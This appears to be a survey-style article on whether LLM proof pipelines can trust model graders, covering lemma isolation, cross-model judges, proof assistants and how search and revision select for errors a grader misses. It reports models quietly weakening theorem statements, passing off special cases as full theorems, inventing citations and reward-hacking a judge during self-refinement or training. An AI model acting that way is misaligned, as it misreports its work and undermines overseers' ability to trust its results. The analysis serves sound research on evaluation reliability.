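| True lemmas | 5 | 4 |
| False lemmas | 18 | 9 |
| True negations | – | 36 |
| False negations | – | 1 |

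With the one-sided test, 18 of the 23 stored statements are false, compared with 10 of 50 with the two-sided test. Exactly one statement in each pair of a lemma and its negation is true, so the second share would stay at one in five however many of the lemmas were false. But most of the improvement comes from the negations, and nine of the 13 lemmas stored in their original form are still false. In these conditions a solver has much better reason to trust a stored disproof than a stored lemma, so the instruction to prove lemmas again is a sensible precaution.

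### Scores and costs

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pipeline scored 87.6% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced (184 of 210 points), at an average cost of about $9 per problem. Dang and colleagues also ran the pipeline with Claude 4.6 Opus, whose score rose from 23.8% with a single call to 85.7%, and with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose score rose from 15.2% to 66.7%.

ProofAutoGrader marked the Claude and DeepSeek solutions. Dang and colleagues do not say outright that it also marked the 87.6% run, but it must have, because they report human marking only for one full run each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The human graders, who included IMO medallists and mathematicians, worked blind, and their marks agreed closely with ProofAutoGrader's. They gave the Gemini 2.5 Pro run more than twice the 24% that the Huang-Yang pipeline had earned with the same model, so the improvement does not depend on a generous automatic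 grader.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's expert-marked leaderboard from March 2026. Aletheia led with 91.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Deep Think with 76.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro without a pipeline had 30.0%. The 87.6% would come second on that list, but the comparison is inexact because it was marked automatically rather than by experts.

At January 2026 prices, one run over all 30 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost a little over 600 dollars, or about 20 dollars a problem. Two runs with a final choice between them cost about 41 dollars a problem. A single run with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash cost about 3 dollars a problem. Even the most expensive of these is roughly a ninth of the 372 dollars a problem that Dang and colleagues estimate for the Huang-Yang pipeline. The trade-off is speed, since systems that make more of their calls in parallel finish sooner.

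It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from isolating lemmas. A single call is a weak baseline for a pipeline that makes many calls, and ordinary loops also improve scores. For example, the small model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* went from 40.7% to 53.4% on the same problems after five rounds of generating, grading and refining, though a different automatic grader scored those results.

Dang and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, the wording of their solver prompt. On the benchmark's 30 easier problems, a single call with their prompt averaged 5.10 points out of 7, against 4.92 with Huang and Yang's. They attribute the rest of the gain to grading, extraction and fresh contexts together. Separating their effects requires runs without the lemma stage on an equal budget, which Dang and colleagues tried on some of the problems the pipeline had solved.

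The scores also do not measure wrong acceptances directly. The pipeline returns its best solution even when none has passed, so its grader may have rejected a solution that got a low mark. A pipeline that scores 87.6% may have accepted very few wrong solutions or several.

### Errors that can still get through

Extraction begins only after the grader has rejected every solution. If a wrong proof receives three perfect scores in the first phase, the pipeline returns it without testing any lemmas. The method can therefore fix a wrong solution that scored 6, but not one that received perfect scores. Even when a proof is rejected, the extractor still has to identify the doubtful step. It does so by reading the old drafts in full, which exposes it to the same misleading context as the grader.

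The extractor can also word a lemma badly. Suppose it wrote the lemma from PB-Adv-019 for 0 ≤ α < 1, mistakenly including α = 0. Every term of S(n) is then 0, and every n divides 0, so the altered lemma is false and a solver could disprove it in one line. The pipeline would correctly store the negation, and the next solvers might abandon a good plan. If the extractor instead left out the word "odd", the lemma would remain true but would no longer be enough, because an even n need not divide the term m·n(n + 1)/2.

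Other systems check the wording separately. *LemmaBench* (2026), which builds a test set from lemmas in research articles, collects the assumptions and definitions each lemma needs, then checks whether the result is self-contained. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translates research mathematics into the formal language Lean and uses a dedicated model call to judge whether each formal statement matches the original. Dang and colleagues' published algorithm goes straight from extraction to proof attempts. Their prompt requires self-contained statements, but no later step compares a statement with the gap it should fill.

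A solver can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct lemma. The lemma from PB-Adv-019 shows that 2r is a whole number, and a careless solver might conclude that r can be any positive multiple of 1/2. But for r = 1/2 the sum in the problem is 1 + 2 + … + n, which equals 3 when n = 2 and is not a multiple of 2. A complete solution must also consider even n. If m = 2r, the sum for n = 2 is 3m, which is even only if m is even, so r must be a whole number. Every positive whole number r works, since the sum is then r·n(n + 1). To catch the careless version, a grader must read the argument from the lemma to the answer, because the lemma itself is correct.

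The system in *Beyond the Library* starts with the joining argument. It proves a theorem in Lean with the supporting lemmas assumed, and only then tries to prove the lemmas. If the lemmas do not imply the theorem, this should become apparent before the system tries to prove them. The extractor of Dang and colleagues also writes a proof that assumes its conjectures, but in ordinary language, so a model again has to check it.

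Testing the lemmas relies on models in the same way. A fresh context removes the old proof, but a solver then writes a new one, which a grader has to judge. The new proof is usually about a smaller claim, which should make it easier to check, but it can be just as plausible and just as wrong. If the model lacks the relevant mathematical knowledge, or repeats a false claim regardless of context, a fresh context does not correct this.

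## The view that the judge must be a different model, a proof assistant or a person

A fresh context cannot correct an error that the model makes in every context, so critics of self-grading conclude that the verdict must come from outside the model. The cheapest outside judge is a model from another developer, and the alternatives are a program that checks formal proofs or a human expert.

A model could be a poor judge of its own proofs for two reasons. It may miss the same errors as a judge that it makes as a solver, so it would accept those errors in anyone's proof. It may also show self-preference, marking a text more favourably because the same model wrote it. Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference, but it removes shared errors only where the two models make different mistakes.

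### How often different models make the same mistake

Most measurements of shared errors use multiple-choice questions, because it is easy to see whether two models picked the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so two models don't count as similar just because both answer many questions correctly. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason to choose a judge that shares neither with the solver. But agreement was also substantially higher between accurate models, so a strong solver and a strong grader will tend to share errors.

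The paper acknowledges that the measure has a weakness because it treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may choose those more often for that reason. An alternative measure by Goel and colleagues also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the probabilities the models assign to their answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

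Instead of taking a majority vote, a solver-grader loop can require every grader to pass the solution, so that one grader that detects the error is enough to prevent a wrong acceptance. The 98.4% is encouraging for such a rule and matters more than the 84.3%, although with 15 models some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. The rule also rejects more correct proofs. If three graders each independently reject 10% of correct proofs, only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of correct proofs pass all three.

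Some of the apparent overlap in models' errors may come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. But the paper attributes some of this agreement to flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong, models that are right will all appear to make the same mistake.

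These tests also differ greatly from grading proofs. A multiple-choice question gives every model the same tempting wrong answer, whereas a proof can go wrong in countless ways, so the 87% is not the rate at which one model would pass another's false proof. The measurements do show that a second model's errors are not independent of the first's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always misses the error in 20 of its 100 wrong proofs. A second model that misses 20% of errors independently would pass about 4 of those 20. If it shares the first model's blind spot in 12 of them, it passes at least 12.

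### QED and its 17 accepted proofs

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for research problems. Its design began with this worry. In the earliest attempts, one model wrote and graded the proofs in separate calls. The grader could not see the solver's reasoning but still often missed subtle flaws, which An and colleagues attribute to a "same-model self-verification bias". They give no error rates for these attempts. No other model graded the same proofs, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was self-preference, shared errors or a weak grader.

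QED keeps the solver and grader in separate calls, and its grader has to work through a fixed series of structural checks before it examines any step of the argument:

1. It compares the original problem word by word with the claim that the proof actually establishes. Any difference, such as an extra assumption or a weaker conclusion, is an automatic failure.
2. It checks that the text answers every part of the problem and contains a real argument, not just a sketch or a survey of the literature.
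3. It looks up each cited source, confirms that the quoted theorem appears there in the same words, and checks that the theorem's conditions hold.
4. It checks the proof's outline, which the solver must write as a tree of subgoals. The subgoals have to imply the main claim, and none may remain open.
5. It applies any further rules that human experts have supplied.

Only a proof that passes all of these gets a step-by-step check, in which the grader quotes the justification for each assertion, lists what it depends on and verifies the calculations. The solver must also mark its hardest original steps and write them out in full, without words such as "clearly".

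The first check addresses the failure behind PB-Adv-011, where the grader judged the proof against the solver's weaker claim instead of the problem. An and colleagues saw a more deceptive version, in which a solver proved a special case and presented it as the original theorem.

The citation check brings in outside evidence without changing the model. When An and colleagues ran the system without this check, a high percentage of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced contained errors, such as an invented theorem or a source that did not contain the stated result. A grader that reads only the proof may be unable to detect such errors, however good it is at logic.

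Users can also add judges from other companies. QED can run Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI side by side, with up to three writing proofs and up to three grading each proof.

For the test, seven experts or expert groups contributed 18 research projects for which they knew of no published proof. QED solved five. In the runs that used GPT-5.5 as both solver and grader, the solver produced 214 candidate proofs. The grader accepted 17, and experts confirmed all of them.

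The figure of 0 out of 17 is the share of the grader's acceptances that are wrong, though An and colleagues call it a false positive rate. The actual false positive rate is unknown because they report no expert marks for the 197 candidates the grader rejected.

The true share of wrong acceptances could also be well above the observed 0 out of 17. If that share is q and the cases are independent, the chance that all 17 are correct is (1 − q)¹⁷. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.16, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on q is about 16%. But the cases may well not be independent. An and colleagues list the run histories of 16 solved statements, 12 of them from a single project on fluid equations. If each of the five solved projects counted as one case, the bound would rise to about 45%.

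On the other hand, the grader accepted no wrong proofs in a test that gave it many chances to do so. If nearly all of the 197 proofs it rejected were incorrect, a grader with a false positive rate of 10% would have accepted about 20 of them, and one with a rate of 2% would have accepted about four.

The result counts against the view that a model cannot judge its own work, because GPT-5.5 both wrote and graded the proofs. The early bias that An and colleagues describe may have disappeared because of the structural checks, a better model, or both. They did not compare a same-model grader with one from another company on the same proofs, so QED's best evidence for reliable grading doesn't show whether a different model would do better.

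### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, replaces the grader's judgement with a mechanical check. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. Barring a bug in the checker, any proof it accepts does prove the formal statement. The program rejects steps that sound right but don't follow, and it gives the same result each time it checks the same proof.

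This guarantee does not cover whether the formal statement means what the original problem asked. If somebody translated PB-Adv-011 into Lean and added the assumption that f is injective, Lean would accept a formal version of the pipeline's first argument as a complete proof, because the gap would now be in the statement instead of the proof.

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters when a model does the translating. The system first works out an answer to a problem in ordinary language. A second model then writes a Lean statement asserting that the answer is correct. A judge, also a language model, compares this statement with the original problem and rejects it if, for example, it leaves out a condition or changes a constant. If the judge accepts the statement, another model tries to prove it in Lean. A wrapper around Lean rejects any proof that alters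 the accepted statement or uses a placeholder or a new axiom to avoid proving something.

They ran the system with and without the judge on the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest in which every answer is a number. The percentages they give correspond to these counts:

| | With the judge | Without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a Lean-checked proof | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
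| Checked proofs with the correct answer | 19 | 6 |
| Checked proofs with a wrong answer | 0 | 5 |

Without the judge, 5 of the 11 checked proofs supported a wrong answer. Lean made no mistake in any of them. Faithfully translating a problem together with a wrong answer produces a false statement, which has no proof, so in each case the formal statement must have differed from the problem. The system also proved fewer statements without the judge, even though it accepted the first statement that Lean could read. Many of those statements were probably mistranslated in ways that made them impossible to prove.

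Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate" because a language model does the judging. The sample is also small, and 0 wrong out of 19 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The comparison with the answer key reveals only mistranslations that change the answer, so it could miss a statement that contains the right number but leaves out a condition that made the problem hard.

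Still, the judge's task is much easier than grading a proof. It compares two short statements, one in English and one in code, instead of following an argument over several pages. *MAGENTA* assumes that a model can confirm such a match more easily than it can write the translation. This is the familiar argument that checking is easier than finding, and it is more convincing here than for proofs because the judge has no skipped steps to fill in.

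Lean's guarantee also does not cover the explanation a person reads. *MAGENTA* solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO with a small model as its reasoner, but Leang and colleagues found that the written solutions did not always match the formal proofs. They added a model call to check whether the two support the same conclusion. A reader who sees only the English text therefore still relies on a model's judgement, even if a correct formal proof exists.

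### When the model changes the statement

A translation can start out correct and become wrong later. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes an example from software. Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove in Rocq that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. A compiler translates programs into another language, and this stage names every intermediate result. Claude wrote nearly all of the roughly 7,800 lines over about 96 hours, while Paraskevopoulou guided it in ordinary language and reviewed the result.

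Her difficulty was with programs that never finish. The usual method gives a program a limited supply of "fuel", which runs down as the program executes. One then proves that whenever the original program runs out of fuel, the translated program also runs out after starting with at least as much. The method fails for this compiler stage because the translated program can take fewer steps. For instance, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original program but only two in the translated one.

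Claude identified the problem and produced a counterexample, but it also quietly changed the statement. It deleted the requirement that the translated program start with at least as much fuel, and set the amount to zero. A program without fuel runs out immediately, so the remaining claim was true but established almost nothing about the compiler. The change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem.

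Rocq handled another of Claude's mistakes in the same project much better. Claude had assumed that two variables could never be the same, and had left unproved the steps that depended on this. It could not prove them later because the assumption was false, so it had to add the case in which the variables are the same. A proof assistant exposes a false assumption inside a proof because the proof can't be finished without it, but it accepts a weakened theorem because that theorem has a valid proof.

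The same tendency can arise in training. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a family of open models to write Lean proofs. They found that if they checked the proofs in the training data but not the statements, the model learned to alter a statement to fit a flawed proof. When they tested the finished models, they counted an attempt as correct only if it contained the original formal statement word for word.

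That rule prevents silent weakening if someone has already written a correct formal statement. Even published collections of formal problems contain errors. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Lean-based system on 40 number theory problems from one such collection, ProverBench, and found four of them faulty.

### An exact check does not repair a bad plan

If Lean grades the proofs and the statement is right, a loop cannot end in a Cognitive Well, because no wrong proof will pass. It can still end in a Cognitive Plateau if the solver keeps using Lean's error messages to repair details of a proof whose basic idea is wrong.

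*Pythagoras-Prover* gives the example of a 1966 Putnam problem, which asks for a proof that the n-th positive integer that is not a perfect square is n plus the square root of n, rounded to the nearest whole number. The model Goedel-Prover-V2 failed on its first attempt and again after receiving Lean's error messages. One of the two rejected proofs works through n up to 16, then attempts to derive a contradiction from the assumption that n is larger. No such contradiction exists, so better Lean code would not have helped. Leang and colleagues report that fresh, independent attempts produced a valid proof within the same computing budget.

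They argue more generally that fresh attempts avoid a weakness of self-correction, in which later rounds inherit an early logical error. Their evidence is a comparison on the 672 problems of PutnamBench:

| Model and method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, fresh attempts | 32 | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with self-correction | 32 | 57 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with self-correction | 184 | 86 |
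| Pythagoras-Prover, fresh attempts | 32 | 48 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, fresh attempts | 1,024 | 88 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, fresh attempts | 2,048 | 93 |

The figures give the argument only limited support. The 1,024 fresh attempts and the 184 attempts with self-correction used about the same compute by the paper's estimate, but a difference of 88 to 86 between two separately trained models is too small to show that either method is better. The only comparison within one model favours self-correction, which took Goedel-Prover-V2 from 43 problems to 57, although each of those attempts included extra rounds. Fixation on a bad plan is a real failure, but feedback can still be useful.

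*MAGENTA* gives stronger evidence for feedback. On the 2026 IMO, between 8 and 16 independent attempts per problem produced a checked solution to only one of the six problems, while correction based on Lean's messages solved all six. However, the system can also abandon a bad plan. After each failed proof, a model decides whether the fault lies in the Lean code or in the mathematics. The system repairs faulty code, but if the mathematics is wrong, it derives the solution again. This can also change the answer, which is necessary when the answer is wrong because no proof attempt could succeed.

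*MechMath* takes a third approach, which resembles the conjecture extraction of Dang and colleagues but uses Lean to find the gaps. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof. When repeated repairs fail, a program replaces a faulty part of the proof with this placeholder and runs Lean again. It replaces only one part at a time, because a single error can cause many others further down, and it continues until Lean accepts the whole proof apart from the placeholders. A model then rewrites each missing part as a separate theorem with only the assumptions it needs, and the system tries to prove that theorem in a clean context.

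So Lean, not a model, identifies the steps that fail and confirms that the rest of the proof works once those steps are filled in. A model still writes the new theorem statements and can get them wrong, but a wrong statement won't fit back into the original proof, so the mistake wastes time without leading to a wrong acceptance.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on the first four problems of the 2025 Putnam, with a limit of 128 model calls per problem. Starting the formal proof afresh each time solved none, repeatedly repairing the same proof solved three, and isolating the gaps solved all four. On the fourth problem, isolation took 114 minutes and cost about 20 dollars, compared with 518 minutes and 56 dollars for repeated repair. Four problems are too few to rank the three approaches. Fresh attempts did succeed, however, in *Pythagoras-Prover*, which used a specially trained model and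 many more attempts.

Isolation also doesn't help when a plan depends on a false step, because the extracted theorem is then false too. *MechMath* has a model look for obvious counterexamples before attempting a proof, and it gives up on a subgoal after too many attempts without progress. Unlike the pipeline of Dang and colleagues, it does not routinely try to prove the negation.

### What an expert adds, and why experts are scarce

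Sometimes the problem itself is wrong. In one of QED's five successful projects, experts asked for a function that satisfied a list of conditions. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as both solver and grader, produced one in the first round with a complete proof. The experts saw that the function was a degenerate case, which meant that their conditions were too weak. They strengthened the conditions, and QED found a function that met the new ones.

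QED's comparison with the problem statement could not have caught this mistake, because the first solution answered the question exactly as written. A proof assistant would also have certified it. Recognising the mistake required someone who knew what the function was for. The experts in the QED test also judged whether the results were new and worthwhile, and compared three of the five with work in established specialist journals.

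A single expert can also approve a wrong proof, since mathematicians overlook errors too. In the QED test, the person who proposed a problem usually checked its proof, and that person knows the subject well but is only one reader. In one project, the expert already had an unpublished proof of the theorem. This removed any doubt about the result but not about QED's argument, because the two proofs were different.

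The greater difficulty is finding people with the time. Two of QED's accepted proofs run to 20 and 15 pages, and few mathematicians work on any given specialist question. Outside the probability projects, An and colleagues asked for at most one expert assessment per problem. They also studied two probability problems in detail rather than removing the system's components one by one across all the projects, because each version would have produced more proofs for volunteers to read. The shortage of readers therefore limits research on graders as well as their use. Producing the proofs was comparatively easy, and each successful project cost between $50 and $1,000.

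A model grader can save experts time. QED's grader reduced 214 candidates to 17, so if a proof takes a day to check (an invented figure), the experts had 17 days of reading instead of 214. But they did not read the 197 rejected candidates, some of which may have been correct.

Formal proofs could in principle save even more time, since an expert would need to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, while the machine checked thousands of lines of proof. Paraskevopoulou, however, recommends reviewing the proofs as well as the statements. She also warns that it is hard to learn to evaluate machine-written proofs without experience writing proofs, which researchers may get less of as models take over the work.

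## Whether refining against a grader selects for errors it misses

Researchers usually measure a grader's error rates on a fixed set of solutions. A loop keeps producing new solutions until the grader accepts one, so the accepted solutions are not a representative sample of what the solver writes. Each round removes flaws the grader detects, which leaves correct solutions and wrong solutions whose flaws it misses. If the solver cannot solve the problem, every solution the grader accepts is wrong.

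This selection effect can arise in two ways. A program can search, generating many candidates and keeping whichever one passes, or it can give the solver the grader's report and have it revise a single candidate to meet the criticism. Huang and Yang's pipeline does both, since it revises each draft and users can run it many times.

### Why repeated grading leaves the hidden errors

Suppose that 90% of a solver's wrong proofs contain an error that the grader usually notices, so that each of them passes a grading with probability 0.05. The other 10% contain an error that it usually overlooks, and pass with probability 0.95. These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that repeated gradings of the same proof are independent. A single grading then accepts

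0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

of the wrong proofs. If every wrong proof passed with probability 0.14, only about one in 19,000 would pass five times in a row. But the errors differ in visibility, and the real figure is

0.9 × 0.05⁵ + 0.1 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.077.

| Passes required in a row | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of these with an overlooked error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 68% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 98% |
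| 5 | 7.7% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 0.4% | over 99.9% |

The first two gradings remove nearly all the proofs with visible errors, and the next three achieve little. Requiring 64 passes, as DeepSeek's search does, helps here because the grader catches the errors it usually misses one time in 20. But a correct proof with a 95% chance of passing each grading would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. This rule therefore needs a grader that almost never rejects a correct proof.

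Real graders miss some errors much more often than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) showed this using published verdicts from eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, to the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight. The actual share was a third.

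Asking more judges made little difference on these problems. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. The vote accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, up from 50.7%, and 95.5% of the correct ones, up from 93.1%. Let F₁ and T₁ be the shares of wrong and correct answers that one call accepts, and Fₖ and Tₖ the shares that a majority of k calls accepts. On any given problem, with enough candidates, the vote makes accepted answers less reliable exactly when

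Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

The two ratios were 1.052 and 1.026 across all the problems together. Individually, 61% of the problems met the condition, although the average reliability hardly changed.

The result was different on GPQA, a set of science questions, where nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call did. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates. Repeated grading works well if most judges catch most of the errors. Neither test involved proofs, and a majority vote is more lenient than a rule that requires every grading to pass.

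### What many runs do to a strict rule

Now suppose that the solver cannot solve the problem, and that in every round it offers a wrong proof that passes with probability 0.3. This is about the rate at which the text for PB-Adv-011 passed when Dang and colleagues graded it 20 more times. Five particular gradings would all pass with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But in a run of 30 rounds the streak can start at any of 26 points, and the chance of at least one streak rises to about 4.4%. Over 100 runs, the chance that at least one run accepts a wrong proof is

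1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

This illustration treats all rounds and runs as independent. It also ignores the rule that ends a run after ten failures in a row; including that rule would lower the figures slightly. Real rounds are not independent, because the solver revises the text only after a failure, so all five passes in a streak are for the same text. If some texts pass more easily than others, streaks will be more common than calculated. But 100 runs of the same model on the same problem may resemble one another, which would make the 99% too high.

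Extra runs do not make the acceptances on any one problem less reliable. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Let a be the probability that an attempt produces a solution that is correct and accepted, and s the probability that it produces an accepted solution of any kind. If the program makes N independent attempts and returns one of the accepted solutions at random, it returns a correct one with probability

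(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but a/s, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, stays the same. More attempts therefore make the program more likely to return a solution, but a returned solution is no more likely to be correct.

The damage appears across a set of problems of mixed difficulty. Take 50 problems on which half of all runs end in an accepted correct proof, and 50 that the solver cannot solve. Let every other run behave as in the calculation above:

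| | One run per problem | 100 runs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 25 | 48 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 3 | 52 |
| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 12% | 52% |

The additional runs nearly double the number of correct solutions. They also produce a wrong solution that the grader accepts for almost every problem the solver cannot solve.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this pattern in programming. They had models write code for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, until a program passed the ordinary unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results. They then used a more extensive set of tests to check whether the program was correct. On HumanEval, the more attempts a model made, the more likely a passing program was to be wrong. Each attempt was independent of the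 last, so the models were not learning to fool the tests. They solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and passing programs were more likely to be wrong on the hard tasks that remained.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a user should allow. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 4, and treated computing as free. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, and it fell to zero when the penalty for errors was high enough.

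These solvers were checked by unit tests rather than a language model, and they received no feedback. Search can therefore undermine any checker that accepts some wrong answers, even if the checker doesn't miss the same errors as the solver and gives it no feedback.

### Rewriting a proof until the grader is satisfied

Revision can go further than search, because it can raise the chance that a wrong proof passes. Take a draft with three small slips, each of which the grader notices with probability 0.8, and one fatal error, which it notices with probability 0.1. If the grader notices each flaw independently, the draft passes with probability

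0.2³ × 0.9 ≈ 0.007.

The solver then repairs the three slips. The proof is still wrong, but it now passes the grader with probability 0.9, and passes five times in a row with probability 0.59. A false positive rate measured on first drafts would greatly understate the chance that the grader accepts this revised proof.

The same example shows why revision is still useful. The grader has a 0.41 probability of detecting the fatal error during those five gradings, and if it does, the solver can try to repair it. How often revision produces a correct proof rather than a polished wrong one depends on how many fatal errors the grader can detect and the solver can repair. If the problem is unsolvable, revision can only polish a wrong proof.

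*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on revision that used essays instead of proofs. The experiment started with 23 personal essays from college applications, and one model acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities scored the essays against the same rubric, three to each essay.

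With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores improved in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but one of their controls makes this doubtful as a full explanation. When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the revisions had mainly exploited the model's blind spots, these scores should have been inflated too, so seeing the earlier rounds must have caused much of the inflation. The gap between judge and human scores was also clear only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds.

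This limits how far the experiment applies to mathematical loops, where the grader normally sees the problem and the current draft but not the earlier conversation. The experiment still shows that scores can rise during revision without any improvement that people recognise. In later work on proofs, Dang and colleagues treat disagreement between ProofAutoGrader and human experts as a possible sign of the same behaviour.

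### The Huang-Yang pipeline on IMO-ProofBench Advanced

A 100-run test by Luong and colleagues ended with accepted solutions to 28 of 30 math problems, but most of these solutions were completely wrong, according to Dang and colleagues.

The original paper largely supports this account. Luong and colleagues report that no run returned a solution on two problems, which leaves 28 acceptances. However, Dang and colleagues say the pipeline's grader gave each accepted solution 7 out of 7, while the original paper describes five passes in a row. They also say the benchmark's automatic grader found the solutions wrong, but the published scores come from human experts.

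The experts gave the pipeline 52 of the 210 available points (24.8%). A solution usually counts as correct if it earns at least 6 points, so at most eight of the 28 accepted solutions could have been correct, and at least 20 (71%) were wrong.

A single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 37 points, 15 fewer than the pipeline. The pipeline accepted solutions to nearly all of the benchmark's 18 newly written problems but earned only 22 points out of 126 on them, compared with 20 for the single call. Most of the improvement came from older problems, especially those from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the score rose from 14 to 22 points out of 42.

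In the single default run by Dang and colleagues, by contrast, ProofAutoGrader gave full marks to all but one of the 15 accepted solutions.

The selection effect predicts a jump like the one from 1 in 15 to at least 20 in 28 when a program searches through many more runs. The jump does not prove the effect, because the budgets and the judges both differed. Dang and colleagues say that ProofAutoGrader misses some of the false positives in the earlier test.

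The judges probably account for part of the difference. The 14 perfect solutions in the default run are worth 98 points from ProofAutoGrader, while the experts gave the much larger search only 52. More runs should normally find more correct proofs. They could do harm because the parallel search ends once any run returns a solution, so a wrong proof that passes early can beat a correct one that needs more revision, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole loss. Measuring the selection effect properly would require giving the same experts the solutions accepted after 1, 10 and 100 runs, without telling them which were which.

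### Training against a model grader

Developers also use graders to reward a model in training, which applies the same selection pressure to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. If the grader gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write it. The error then appears in first drafts, even on new problems, before any loop begins.

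*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how far a grader's scores can drift from quality in this way. It trained models against judges with 1.7 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before giving a score, on tasks whose answers no program can check exactly. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the same outputs separately, and its scores served as the standard of quality.

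All the trained models eventually earned very high scores from the judge used in training. But the larger model's scores for models trained against a non-reasoning judge fell to a very low level while their training scores kept rising. Its scores for models trained against a reasoning judge peaked higher and fell less, but they still fell as training went on.

The larger judge is also a model, so these results show growing disagreement between two graders rather than a measured loss of correctness. The tasks were also not mathematical proofs. Still, the training judge scored every model highly, so its scores alone would not have indicated a problem.

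Training a solver against its own grader, as DeepSeek did, also risks selecting for errors the grader misses, although retraining the grader as the solver improves should keep the same errors from being rewarded indefinitely.

### Whether a better grader breaks the effect

Defenders of self-grading can argue that the trouble lies in weak graders rather than in selection. The calculation for 100 runs gives them a good deal of support, because the result depends heavily on how often a wrong proof passes a single grading:

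| Chance that a wrong proof passes one grading | Wrong acceptance in one 30-round run | At least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.4% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 2% |

If a stricter prompt lowers the pass rate from 0.3 to 0.1, five passes in a row become unlikely again, even with 100 runs. Stricter grading can therefore keep the loop from accepting wrong solutions when the grader has some chance of detecting each error.

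It is much less effective against errors that the grader hardly ever sees. Suppose that a stricter grader rejects every wrong proof except one kind, which appears in only one run in 100 but passes each grading with probability 0.95. If such a proof gets one attempt at five passes, the chance of accepting at least one in 100 independent runs is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.95⁵)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54.

The grader in this example has a false positive rate of just under 1% for a single grading, yet the search ends in a wrong acceptance more than half the time. The outcome of a long search depends on whether the solver can still produce errors that the grader misses, which an average error rate does not show.

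Selection does not seem to make every loop unreliable, since some real systems have searched widely without an obvious problem. Experts confirmed all 17 proofs that QED's grader accepted, and for every contest problem that DeepSeek's system fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 gradings.

A strict grader is not enough to produce good solutions. Dang and colleagues removed the lemma stage from their pipeline but kept the solvers and the strict grader. They allowed about 2.1 million tokens per problem, as much as the full pipeline uses on its hardest problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reduced version scored 34.3% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, compared with 55% for the full pipeline.

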